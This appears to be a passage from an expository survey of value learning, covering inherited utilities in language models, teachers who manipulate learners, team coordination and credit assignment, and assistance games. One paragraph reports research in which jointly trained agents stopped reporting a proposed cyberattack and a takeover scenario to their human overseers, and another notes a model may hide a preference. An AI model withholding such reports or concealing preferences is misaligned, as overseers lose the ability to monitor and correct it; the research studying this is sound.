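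A student that copied GPT-4o's fitted utility function would also copy those exchange rates. Choosing a different teacher might not help much, since Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable. They suspected overlapping training data was the reason.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to give a model a better teacher, a simulated citizens' assembly. Real citizens' assemblies bring together a representative sample of the public to deliberate on contentious issues. In the simulation, a large Llama model answered each question in the role of six different citizens. The citizens' ages, occupations and incomes came from US census data, and each was a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability. If four of the six preferred option A, the target for that question was a 67% probability of A.

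The researchers trained a smaller Llama model towards these targets on 10,196 questions and tested it on 2,550 others. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly decreased. On open-ended questions, it picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that the model still used its utilities. But most of its open-ended answers didn't follow its utilities before or after training, so changing its answers to A-or-B questions gives only limited control over what it does.

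The choice of teacher is debatable too. The simulated citizens voted without deliberating, and one language model produced all their votes by predicting how Americans with certain profiles would answer. If its predictions for retired farmers reflect a prejudice, for example, the student learns that prejudice instead of the farmers' views.

### Whether those preferences are stable

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised a more basic objection to the exchange rates in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in the same countries. On a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, they too found a hierarchy of countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries got the same score. They concluded that the model largely constructs its answers in response to how a question is put.

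Their other tests gave similar results. Reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Models comparing job applicants' cover letters gave clearly different ratings when they had to explain their reasoning first. Prompting didn't make the models represent a particular country reliably either. Even with an optimised prompt, their answers differed from people's on average 1.94 times as much as the answers of people in different countries differed from each other.

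Mazeika and colleagues had run their own robustness checks. GPT-4o's fitted utilities remained highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options or placed the question within a long software task. None of these variations allowed "no preference" as an answer, which was the change that altered the results for Khan and colleagues.

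The neutral answers don't settle the matter, because they have two possible explanations. GPT-4o may be indifferent and produce small, meaningless leanings when forced to choose, or it may have a preference that it learned in training not to state. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model may deny favouring any country if asked outright. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how the model's preferences produce its answers, which is the same difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann identified for human teachers. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates, and they conceded that preferences may be stable in narrow cases. For now, a student that copied GPT-4o's utilities would get a different function depending on whether the questionnaire had a middle option, which is a good reason not to copy them.

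### Teachers who differ only by chance

Copying a group might be safer than copying any single teacher, since one person's quirks may cancel another's. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, studied when this works. They assumed that teacher i acts optimally for the weights

w_i = w* + η_i

where w* is a standard that all the teachers share and η_i is that teacher's random deviation from it. They borrowed the justification from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. People who know the same language still make slips when they are tired or distracted, and people who share moral rules may likewise apply them imperfectly.

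The student can reuse Abbeel and Ng's single-teacher method by pooling one demonstration from each teacher and matching the average feature totals. Judged by the shared standard w*, it then does about as well as someone who picks a teacher at random each time and follows that teacher's policy. With three features and γ = 0.9, the guarantee requires about 80,000 teachers to bring the student within 1 point of that result with 95% confidence, on a scale where totals run from about −17 to 17. This is a worst-case figure, and Noothigattu and colleagues pointed out that an earlier system for ethical dilemmas had drawn on 1.3 million people.

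Following a random teacher is usually worse than following the best policy, since some teachers behave badly by the shared standard. Adding more teachers doesn't close this gap. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in the worst case no algorithm can do better, even if it knows exactly what share of all teachers follows each policy.

A version of their example shows why. Suppose people choose between three drinks by taste and speed. The first scores 0.5 on both, the second scores 1 for taste and −0.5 for speed, and the third has those two scores reversed. By a shared standard that gives both features a weight of 1, the first drink is worth 1 and each of the others 0.5. A person whose own weights are 1.5 for taste and 0.5 for speed gets 1.25 from the second drink and 1 from the first, so she chooses the second. If people's weights vary enough, a third of them will choose each drink. The student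 then sees three equally popular options, and following a random teacher is worth 0.67 on average by the shared standard.

With two more features, Noothigattu and colleagues could construct a second shared standard that also splits the teachers into equal thirds but makes a different option best. The student then can't tell which standard is true, however many teachers it observes. When the task is a single repeated choice, however, the researchers could recover the best policy under some further strict assumptions, whenever the data are sufficient to identify it.

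Averaging also doesn't remove faults that the teachers share. If everyone in the building leaves rubbish in the hallway, so does the average resident. And many disagreements come from different preferences rather than mistakes. Ines likes the flat at 22 °C and her husband Tom likes it at 18 °C, and neither is misjudging a temperature that they both really want.

### Teachers who gain by misleading the student

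People whose wants conflict may try to influence what the student learns. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extended the assistance game from one human to several. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, but each person cares only about their own.

Suppose the robot watches how Ines and Tom set the thermostat and then keeps the flat at the average. If both are honest, it chooses 20 °C. Tom can do better by setting the thermostat to 14 °C while the robot watches, since the average of 22 and 14 is 18. Fickinger and colleagues derived the general rule for students that match average feature totals. A person who wants the robot to end up with the totals μ should provide a demonstration as close as possible to

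N × μ − (sum of the other people's totals)

where N is the number of people. For Tom, this gives 2 × 18 − 22 = 14. They also showed that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so nobody can count on the calculation being too hard.

Ines can respond by exaggerating in the other direction. If the thermostat goes from 10 to 30 °C, they will eventually demonstrate 30 and 10. The robot again chooses 20, but many other couples would have given it the same demonstrations. In a larger household, where more people exaggerate in one direction than in the other, the result could also end up far from the honest average.

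A cleverer way of combining the demonstrations won't solve this in general. Fickinger and colleagues applied a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about collective decisions. It implies that a system can guarantee everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if one person decides, there are just two possible outcomes, or the system is a lottery between systems of these two unattractive kinds.

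They compared the problem with Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, which learned from its users in 2016. Pranksters who knew that it was learning fed it many extreme messages, and in less than 24 hours they had made it post racist comments. People whose ordinary conversations had ended up in a training set would have had no reason to do so.

This suggested a remedy, which is to learn from actions that have real consequences for the teacher. Tom has to live at 14 °C while he misleads the robot. Fickinger and colleagues wrote a person's total payoff as

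β × (reward from the demonstration) + (reward from what the robot does afterwards)

where β measures how much the demonstration itself matters. Suppose Tom loses 1 point for each degree away from 18. Each degree of exaggeration costs him β points during the demonstration and gains him half a point afterwards, because it shifts the average by half a degree. He should be honest if β is greater than 0.5. Fickinger and colleagues proved that honesty is always best if β is large enough. In a vote between three people on three options, raising β from 0 to 1 reduced the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from one third to one ninth.

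The weight β depends on how long the robot will act on what it has learned. If Tom demonstrates for a week and the robot then controls the heating for a year, β is about 1/52, and Tom gains by misleading the robot. The remedy is therefore weakest for a student that learns briefly and then acts for a long time, which is where a copied utility function would be most useful.

People also gain less from manipulating the robot when they want similar things. An earlier workshop version, also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, tested pairs of simulated people on a small grid with three features. One person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. She did best by demonstrating honestly when her partner cared only about the first feature, but did better by misleading the robot when her partner cared only about the third.

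Even with honest teachers, the robot needs a common scale before it can add up their rewards. In one model, the workshop paper assumes that each person's rewards over all the options sum to 1. This gives everybody the same influence, however strongly they feel. The translation in *EMOTE* has the same weakness.

### Learning from the people one values

Children also have to choose whom to copy, and they grow up among adults who disagree. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed a model of how they do it. Each person i in the model cares about her own welfare R_i and that of others:

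U_i = (1 − c_i) R_i + c_i Σ a_ij R_j

The sum runs over all other people j, c_i measures how much she cares about others in general, and a_ij measures how much she cares about person j. Unlike in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, her concern can differ from person to person. How much she cares about each person depends mostly on the weights she gives to a few principles, such as helping relatives, helping members of her own group, returning favours and helping everyone. The rest is personal attachment.

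A learner first infers other people's weights from their behaviour, assuming that members of a group tend to have similar ones. She then moves her own weights towards those of the people she values, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues called *external alignment*. She chooses weights w_L that minimise

Σ a_Li × (distance between w_L and w_i)²

The learner adopts an average of other people's weights, in which the people she values most count most. Suppose a girl values her mother three times as much as a teacher. Her mother gives the principle of helping everyone a weight of 0.1, and the teacher gives it 0.5. The girl then adopts a weight of (3 × 0.1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.2. Because she now cares somewhat more about strangers, their values begin to influence her too, and the process repeats. The copying rule, applied to these weights, is the special case in which the learner values only one person.

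In simulations with 20 families, learners with a strong attachment to a parent adopted the parent's values, while those with a weaker attachment ended up closer to their group's average. A widely admired person with impartial values could make a whole society less parochial within a generation. But learners copy the people they value whether or not those people deserve it, so a demagogue could use the same mechanism to narrow people's concern to their own group, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues noted.

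It also can't produce values that aren't a mixture of existing ones. To explain how moral ideas change without an exemplar, the model includes *internal alignment*, in which the learner adjusts her principles to fit her feelings about particular people. For example, a father with homophobic views may discover that his child is gay. He values the child more than his principles justify, and he can remove the conflict by giving more weight to people in general. Huckleberry Finn faces a similar conflict when he grows fond of Jim, who has escaped from slavery.

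A student with this ability could outgrow its teacher's prejudices without anyone having to define good conduct for it. But the father could also resolve the conflict by loving his child less, or by treating the child as an exception. In the simulations, hating one person was enough to make an impartial learner more parochial. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the simulated attachments by hand and offered the model as an account of human learning. A designer building it into a machine would have to decide whom the machine should be attached to, and so would again be choosing its teachers.

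## Several agents with one common utility

Suppose Ines buys a second robot and gives it an exact copy of the first one's utility function. Neither robot has any reason to cheat the other or bargain with it, because any outcome is worth the same to both. But they can still fail to coordinate. On some mornings both make a pot of coffee, and on others neither does because each leaves it to the other.

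### What a common utility removes

The economists Marschak and Radner (1958) studied such groups in *Economic Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defined a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Team theory is about who should decide what, who should know what, and which rule each member should follow. It lies between the theory of individual choice, which has only one decision-maker, and game theory, where the players may want different things.

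We can calculate what a piece of information is worth to a team. Suppose one robot works in the kitchen and another in the bedroom, where it can see whether Ines is awake. Making a pot of coffee is worth 10 points if she is awake, but loses 4 points in wasted beans if she is asleep, because the coffee goes cold. She is awake on half of all mornings. If the kitchen robot always makes coffee, the average is (10 − 4)/2 = 3. If the bedroom robot tells it when she is awake, and it makes coffee only then, the average is 5. The message is therefore worth sending as long as sending it reduces utility by less than 2 points.

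The kitchen robot can also believe the message, since the bedroom robot has nothing to gain by lying, unlike Tom, who set the thermostat too low in order to mislead a robot.

A team's payoff can reflect the goals of the organisation's leader rather than a mixture of the members' wishes. *Incentives in Teams*, an article on the economics of organisations, considers teams of this kind. Here, Ines has the leader's role.

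Two robots that copy the teacher's utility function have a common utility only if the copies are literal. With self-referring copies, each robot wants coffee for itself, so the robots compete for the last cup even though their utility functions are written the same way. The robots also lack a common utility if they infer the teacher's wants separately and make different mistakes. If one concludes that she likes the flat at 22 °C and the other at 20 °C, they will keep correcting each other's thermostat settings.

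### Choosing the same door

Boutilier (1996) brought the idea into artificial intelligence in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*. He extended the Markov decision process to several agents who share one utility function and asked how far single-agent methods would still work. The assistance game is a later example with two players.

Agents that share a utility function may still not know which of several good plans to follow. Suppose two robots have to carry a table out through the same door and can't talk. Their utility is 1 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. Both doors are equally good, so even a perfect copy of Ines's utility function gives them no reason to prefer either. If each picks at random, their average utility is 0.5. With ten robots choosing at random between two doors, the chance that all ten choose the same one is 1 in 512.

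Language models have the same problem. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) points out that two agents with a shared reward may have several optimal joint actions in the same state and must still choose the same one.

Boutilier discussed two remedies. The designer can impose a convention, such as "always take the left door", which raises the average to 1. The robots can also learn a convention by choosing at random until they match and then sticking with that door, which loses them only one point on average before they agree. He focused on coordination at individual states, so the agents can settle what to do at the doors without negotiating a plan for the whole day.

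Trying to predict the other robot can make things worse. If each robot expects the other to repeat its last choice and moves to that door, two robots that start at different doors will swap places forever. If just one of them stayed where it was, they would end up at the same door.

The robots can also agree on the wrong plan. Suppose Ines gets 10 points if both robots use the left door, 1 if both use the right door, and none if they use different doors. A robot that expects its partner to go right should go right too. If both do this, each is making the best choice given what the other does, but Ines gets 1 point instead of 10 every time.

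Later researchers turned this setting into a general problem for learning algorithms. *Learning to coordinate* (2022) describes *common-interest stochastic games*, in which agents play a series of games, all receive the same payoff in each one, and influence which game comes next through their actions.

### What each agent can see

In Boutilier's model, all the agents have the same information. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, dropped that assumption. In their *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP), the next state and a single reward depend on the actions of all the agents, but each agent's policy has to choose actions using only that agent's own observations.

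The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose a robot has two actions and, after each step, sees one of two things. A policy for three steps needs one choice for the first step, two for the second and four for the third. That makes seven choices and 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, or 16,384 pairs for two robots. A policy for ten steps needs 1,023 choices, so each robot has about 10³⁰⁸ possible policies.

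A single agent has just as many plans, but it can replace its whole history with one estimate of how likely each state is, and plan from that. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that such estimates are not generally available when there are several agents. The kitchen robot's best action depends on the state of the flat and on what the bedroom robot has seen, because that determines what the bedroom robot will do.

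Bernstein and colleagues measured how much harder this makes the problem for plans of limited length. If one agent sees the full state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If one agent has only a partial view, there is probably no polynomial-time method. For two or more agents with separate partial views, they proved that no such method exists, because the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP). Solving it exactly most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

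The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor, in which only certain tiles may lie next to each other. The environment privately gives each of two agents the position of one square, and each must name a tile for its square. They avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to the same correctly tiled floor. Neither agent knows which square the other was given, so they can be sure of success only if they agreed on a complete floor beforehand. Describing the two positions takes few steps even when the floor is enormous. For a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the game lasts about 40 steps, but the agents need a plan for more than a million squares.

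The result is about finding the best plan in the worst case, so it doesn't mean that two household robots can't find a good one. Some restrictions also make the problem easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), it becomes NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the whole state and no agent's actions affect what another agent experiences. That is still hard, but much less so. If the agents also share a single goal state and every step carries the same penalty, a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, though a goal alone doesn't make it easier.

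Free and instant communication would also remove the difficulty, because the robots could pool their observations and act as a single agent. Bernstein and colleagues were interested in cases where communication has a drawback, such as two robots having to stop pushing a box to talk. They also assumed a central planner who writes all the policies in advance. Two robots that learn separately from Ines don't have such a planner unless somebody provides one.

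### Who deserves the credit

If the robots are still learning, each also has to work out whether its own actions helped. Suppose three robots are available to carry a box that needs only two. Each robot receives the team's reward G, which is 1 if at least two carry the box and 0 otherwise. A robot that stands idle while the other two carry the box still earns 1, so it learns that standing idle works. If all three learn this, none of them will carry the box.

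Wolpert and Tumer proposed paying each agent for the difference it makes:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z is what all the agents do, and "z without i" is the same situation with agent i doing nothing. For the three robots, this gives:

| Robots carrying | Team reward G | Difference reward for each carrier | Difference reward for each idle robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
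| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all three robots carry, each earns nothing, because the other two could manage without it. When only two carry, each carrier earns 1 and the idle robot earns nothing. Together the two carriers earn 2, which is more than the team earns, so the difference reward is a signal for learning and not a way to divide the team's earnings.

The difference reward doesn't conflict with the team's goal. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's behaviour changes D_i and G by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls private rewards with this property *factored*. The common reward is also factored, but it is noisy. Suppose 100 robots collect litter and each finds a piece half the time. For any one robot, the other 99 make the total vary by about 5 pieces from round to round,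 which hides the single piece that robot adds. The difference reward removes this variation and leaves only what the robot found.

Other ways to reward individuals can set them against the team. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, simulated agents choose which of seven nights to attend. An obvious rule is to divide each night's reward equally among those who come. Suppose (with invented numbers) that Tuesday is worth 10 in total with four guests and 9 with five. The fifth guest gets 9/5 = 1.8 for coming, although the group loses 1 point. Under the difference reward, she would get −1. She also needs to know only about Tuesday, because the other nights cancel out, whereas the common reward requires somebody to add up all seven. According to *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), using the common reward in a large computer network would mean telling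 every router the throughput of the entire network at each step.

But the difference reward requires someone to know what would have happened without the agent, and it doesn't solve the coordination problem. When all three robots carry the box, any one of them can leave without loss to the team. If all three leave at once, the box falls and they all earn 0, and one robot that returns alone still earns 0.

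*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to pairs of language models. One model, the Thinker, writes reasoning about a maths problem, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the answer. In some pairs, the Solver did better alone. With a shared reward, the Thinker gets full credit for a correct answer even if its reasoning was useless. Li and colleagues therefore also had the Solver answer without the Thinker and based the Thinker's reward on the difference between the two results.

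Counterfactual credit had mixed results compared with the shared reward. With four base models, it raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, a much smaller test, accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points for three of the models and fell by 12.5 for the other. With a different training algorithm, another model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with counterfactual credit and 87.0% with the shared reward. The comparison also somewhat favours counterfactual credit, because that method used extra computation to check the Solver's answers.

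A less drastic change keeps the shared reward but alters what each agent compares it with. Many developers train language models by running the same task several times and reinforcing what the model did in the runs that beat the average. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can destabilise training when agents have different roles. Suppose six of ten attempts succeed, but a checking agent takes part only in the four hardest, of which one succeeds. Against the overall average of 0.6, the checker looks bad however well it checks. Feng and colleagues instead compared each agent's rewards with the average for the attempts it took part in, which here is 0.25. This improved average accuracy over the standard method by 5.6% on maths and 15.2% on search tasks, and largely eliminated sudden jumps in training.

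Other researchers add rewards for steps toward the team's goal. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write such rewards as short programs, and found the largest gains where agents get in each other's way. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a method that discourages free-riding by having agents contribute in turn to a public good. These extra rewards can help, but each one could also reward something that Ines doesn't want.

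### Language-model agents trained on one reward

Agents can also learn to work together without any individual credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to run small organisations. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. The copies communicate through a message board and all receive the same reward for the organisation's result. Zarov and colleagues note that game-playing agents trained on a team reward alone had already matched methods designed to assign credit.

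After 200 training steps, an organisation with up to eight specialists scored 39.0% on a test of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. It beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 points higher across all 16, but it didn't help with coding. Most of the benefit came from doing more work, since a single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain, though it took about three times as long. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight.

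During training, the specialists became more helpful to one another. The share of runs in which one planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to almost 60%. But they became less cooperative in one test, a *stag hunt* with eight agents. Each could take a hare for a guaranteed 4 tokens or go for a stag, which paid more but only if at least six agents chose it. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents worried more about what the others would do, even though they all had the same weights. They didn't talk more about their own interests.

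In another game, agents could contribute to a common fund. Their average contribution fell from 81% of what they had to 31% midway through training, then recovered to about 50%. When they could punish those who didn't contribute, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout. The agents had shared one reward in training, but each had its own payoff in these games. They seem to have learned to work for a shared reward when there was one, which is different from learning to care about each other.

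The most worrying change concerned people outside the organisation. In one scenario, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack. It never joined, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the plan to the humans in charge fell from 77% to 0%. Reports also became rare in a scenario about taking control from a human committee. In a third, about an unsafe product, they fell and then mostly recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggested that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, but their experiments didn't isolate the cause. They also didn't train a single agent with the same amount of computation for comparison. We therefore can't tell how much of the change is due to the common reward, but agents that share a goal with each other don't necessarily share it with the people they work for.

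### Agents that adopt each other's utilities

Two agents that copy each other don't necessarily end up with a common utility. If Ines adopts Tom's utility function while he adopts hers, they only swap functions, and doing it again swaps them back. They would reach a common utility if only one of them copied, or if both adopted the sum of the two functions.

Swapping can still be enough to produce cooperation. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players get 1 each. Suppose instead that the players, Tom and Ines, each care only about the other's payoff. If Tom cooperates, Ines can give him 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. If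 he defects, she can give him 5 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. She should therefore cooperate whatever he does. The same reasoning applies to him, so they both cooperate and get 3 each.

Swapping fails in another simple game. Ines and Tom have two slices of cake, and each can take or defer. If only one takes, that person gets both slices. If both take, they get one each, and if both defer, the cake spoils. Two selfish people would both take. But if Ines cares only about Tom's payoff, taking can only hurt him. If he takes, her deferring gives him two slices instead of one, and if he defers, he gets nothing whatever she does. The same is true for Tom, so both defer and neither gets any cake.

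| What each player maximises | Prisoner's dilemma | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1 each | 1 each |
| The other's payoff | 3 each | 0 each |
| The sum of both | 3 each | 1 each |

Maximising the sum of the payoffs works in both games because the sum also includes the taker's enjoyment. In the cake game, taking never lowers the total and raises it if the other person defers. But as before, adding the payoffs requires a common scale.

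A little self-interest doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose Ines and Tom each give the other's payoff 90% of the weight and their own 10%. Each would now rather take both slices than see them thrown away, but would still prefer the other to have them, so they have to coordinate on who takes the cake. If both follow the same rule and neither can gain by changing it, each takes the cake with 20% probability, and it still gets thrown away 64% of the time.

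Zarov and colleagues saw a similar failure in one of their tests, although those agents had not swapped utilities. Eight agents were in a shelter that was running out of air, and two had to leave to save the other six. In 2 of the 30 runs with the final model, the crew drew lots, but most of those picked declined to go and nobody else volunteered. One agent offered to leave if the group thought it should, but it was still there when the air ran out. A binding lottery would have solved the problem, just as a convention about which door to use does.

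### Joining a team with an unknown goal

The agents discussed so far were all given their common utility function. A student that joins an existing team may have to infer it, as in *ad hoc teamwork*, where an agent has to help a team it has never worked with. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) describes this problem as having three parts: identifying the task, identifying how the teammates behave, and planning a response.

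Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, developed a method for a student that can watch its teammates but doesn't know their reward. Before the student meets them, it trains with many simulated teammates whose rewards combine a few known components in random proportions. It learns one policy that takes those proportions as an input. When it joins a real team, it compares its new teammates' behaviour with the recorded behaviour of the simulated ones, estimates their reward from the closest matches, and feeds the estimate into its policy without retraining.

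Zhang and colleagues proved that a student learning from the inferred reward will converge on the best policy for the true reward, provided its estimates are unbiased. Unbiased estimates can be wrong individually, but their errors average out to zero. A student that always uses the single most probable reward doesn't have this guarantee, because its errors may all be in the same direction. This is a reason to prefer the probability-weighted average when a student has several candidates for the teacher's utility.

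The guarantee is weaker than it looks. The supporting argument shows that with unlimited data, the inferred rewards predict the teammates' behaviour correctly, but different rewards can predict the same behaviour, so the inferred ones may still be wrong. The proof also treats all the students as a single learner that sees everything, which leaves out coordination and private information. And it covers a student that keeps learning, whereas the tested version used policies trained in advance.

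In experiments with a chase game, the student adapted within 5 to 10 rounds of play when its teammates changed their goals. In combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft, the teammates' rewards ranged from conservative (keep your own side healthy) to aggressive (damage the enemy). On one map, Zhang and colleagues paired the student with 11 kinds of teammate. It earned an average reward of 2.31 by the teammates' standard, compared with 2.07 for an agent that always played aggressively and 1.80 for the best agent trained on varied rewards without inferring them. The student outperformed the other agents with nine of the 11 kinds. Its largest advantage came with a mixed group, half conservative and half balanced, where it earned 1.98 and the next best agent earned 1.21. On the hardest maps, the improvement was up to 50%.

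All the teammates were programs, and in StarCraft the student mainly had to infer how they balanced two goals it already knew about. Real teammates may have goals the student doesn't know about. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) met a related difficulty in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, where they inferred a separate reward for each member of a team. Their method starts from a set of typical reward profiles, and they found that choosing the right profiles was crucial to recovering the true rewards.

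## Serving the teacher's utility while still uncertain about it

A student that has adopted a false copy of its teacher's utility function has no reason to let her correct the copy. In the assistance game, the robot always aims to maximise the human's reward and never adopts its estimate of that reward as its own goal. Only its beliefs about the reward change.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game for two players, a human H and a robot R. It consists of:

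- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, of which one is true
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives both players the same reward
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

Only the human knows the true θ. In Ines's kitchen, θ could be the weights she gives to hot coffee, waiting and waking the baby. At each step both players act and see what the other did. The robot then chooses actions to maximise

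E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) | everything the robot has observed ]

The robot remains uncertain about θ, and anything Ines does can be evidence about it. A copying robot would instead replace θ with its estimate. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell Ines to teach, because both benefit when the robot knows more about θ.

The game is a special case of the problem that Bernstein and colleagues proved hard, in which several agents with separate partial views share one reward. It is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single imaginary coordinator could plan for both players, and that the number of hidden states in the coordinator's problem is the number of states in the game times the number of possible values of θ. The robot doesn't need to remember the full history, because some best pair of policies depends only on the current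 state and the robot's beliefs about θ.

Even this smaller problem can be very difficult. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that earlier algorithms do well in tests but lack a proof that they learn to play optimally, and that finding the best equilibrium is intractable in general. The best pair of policies also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a plan beforehand. Without that agreement, they face the same coordination problem as two robots choosing a door.

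### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated the game with a human who wants office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She acts first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose the robot considers all values of θ equally likely at first. It expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. A staple is then worth 5/6 on average, so 90 staples are worth 75. The table gives the expected value of each of the robot's options.

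| The human makes | Average θ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1/6 | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | 75 |

The robot needs only the average of θ to fill in the table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general for games where the robot first learns and then acts alone. Once the robot can't learn any more, its best policy is the one that would be best if θ equaled its average estimate. Its later actions can't depend on evidence it will never receive, so it can average the rewards first and plan afterwards.

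After the learning phase, the assistance robot behaves exactly like a copying robot that has adopted the probability-weighted average of its candidate utility functions. Any advantage of the assistance design must therefore come from better teaching during the learning phase or from letting the robot keep learning while it works.

### Why the human should teach

IRL usually assumes that the teacher is simply doing the task as well as she can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered this flaw less obvious and harder to fix than the problem of the robot that wants coffee. Somebody who makes coffee efficiently doesn't stop to show where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot has sat on the hotplate too long.

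The office supplies example shows what the human can gain by teaching. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot then infers that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gets 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

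Making one of each gives a total utility of 1 + 50 = 51, while making two staples gives (2 + 90)(1 − θ), so one of each is at least as good when θ is 41/92 or more. By symmetry, it is at least as good as two paperclips when θ is 51/92 or less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same limits for the best equilibrium, whereas an expert who ignores the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. They concluded that in some games, a human who knows how the robot learns should not demonstrate like an expert, even though the robot expects her to.

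In this example, teaching helps only slightly on average. If all values of θ are equally likely, the expert's way of demonstrating leads to an average total of 69, and teaching raises it by about 0.27. Teaching should matter more when the robot has to learn more than one number.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task. A human steered a robot across a grid, and the robot was then placed somewhere at random and had to find rewarding squares by itself. The reward depended on 3 or 10 features. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. To produce an instructive demonstration, the researchers chose the path τ that maximised

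φ(τ) · θ − η × (distance between φ_θ and φ(τ))²

Here φ(τ) gives the path's feature totals, φ_θ gives the totals the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and η sets how much the human is willing to sacrifice for teaching. Such a path might visit two good areas instead of one.

An experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen rewards. The instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate estimates of the reward, with both 3 and 10 features. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be fairly reliable but not perfect. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many rewards that predicted the same path. The human was simulated and knew exactly how the robot learned, so the experiment shows what good teaching can achieve but not how well people teach.

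*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a related limit on what a robot can learn from an expert who isn't teaching. Suppose Ines either wants only coffee or is equally happy with coffee or tea, and the robot considers the two possibilities equally likely. She makes coffee. Even if she never makes mistakes, the robot can be only two thirds sure that she wants only coffee, because someone who likes both equally would have made coffee half the time. If the robot knows that she is teaching, it can be sure after one cup, because she would have made tea to show that she likes both.

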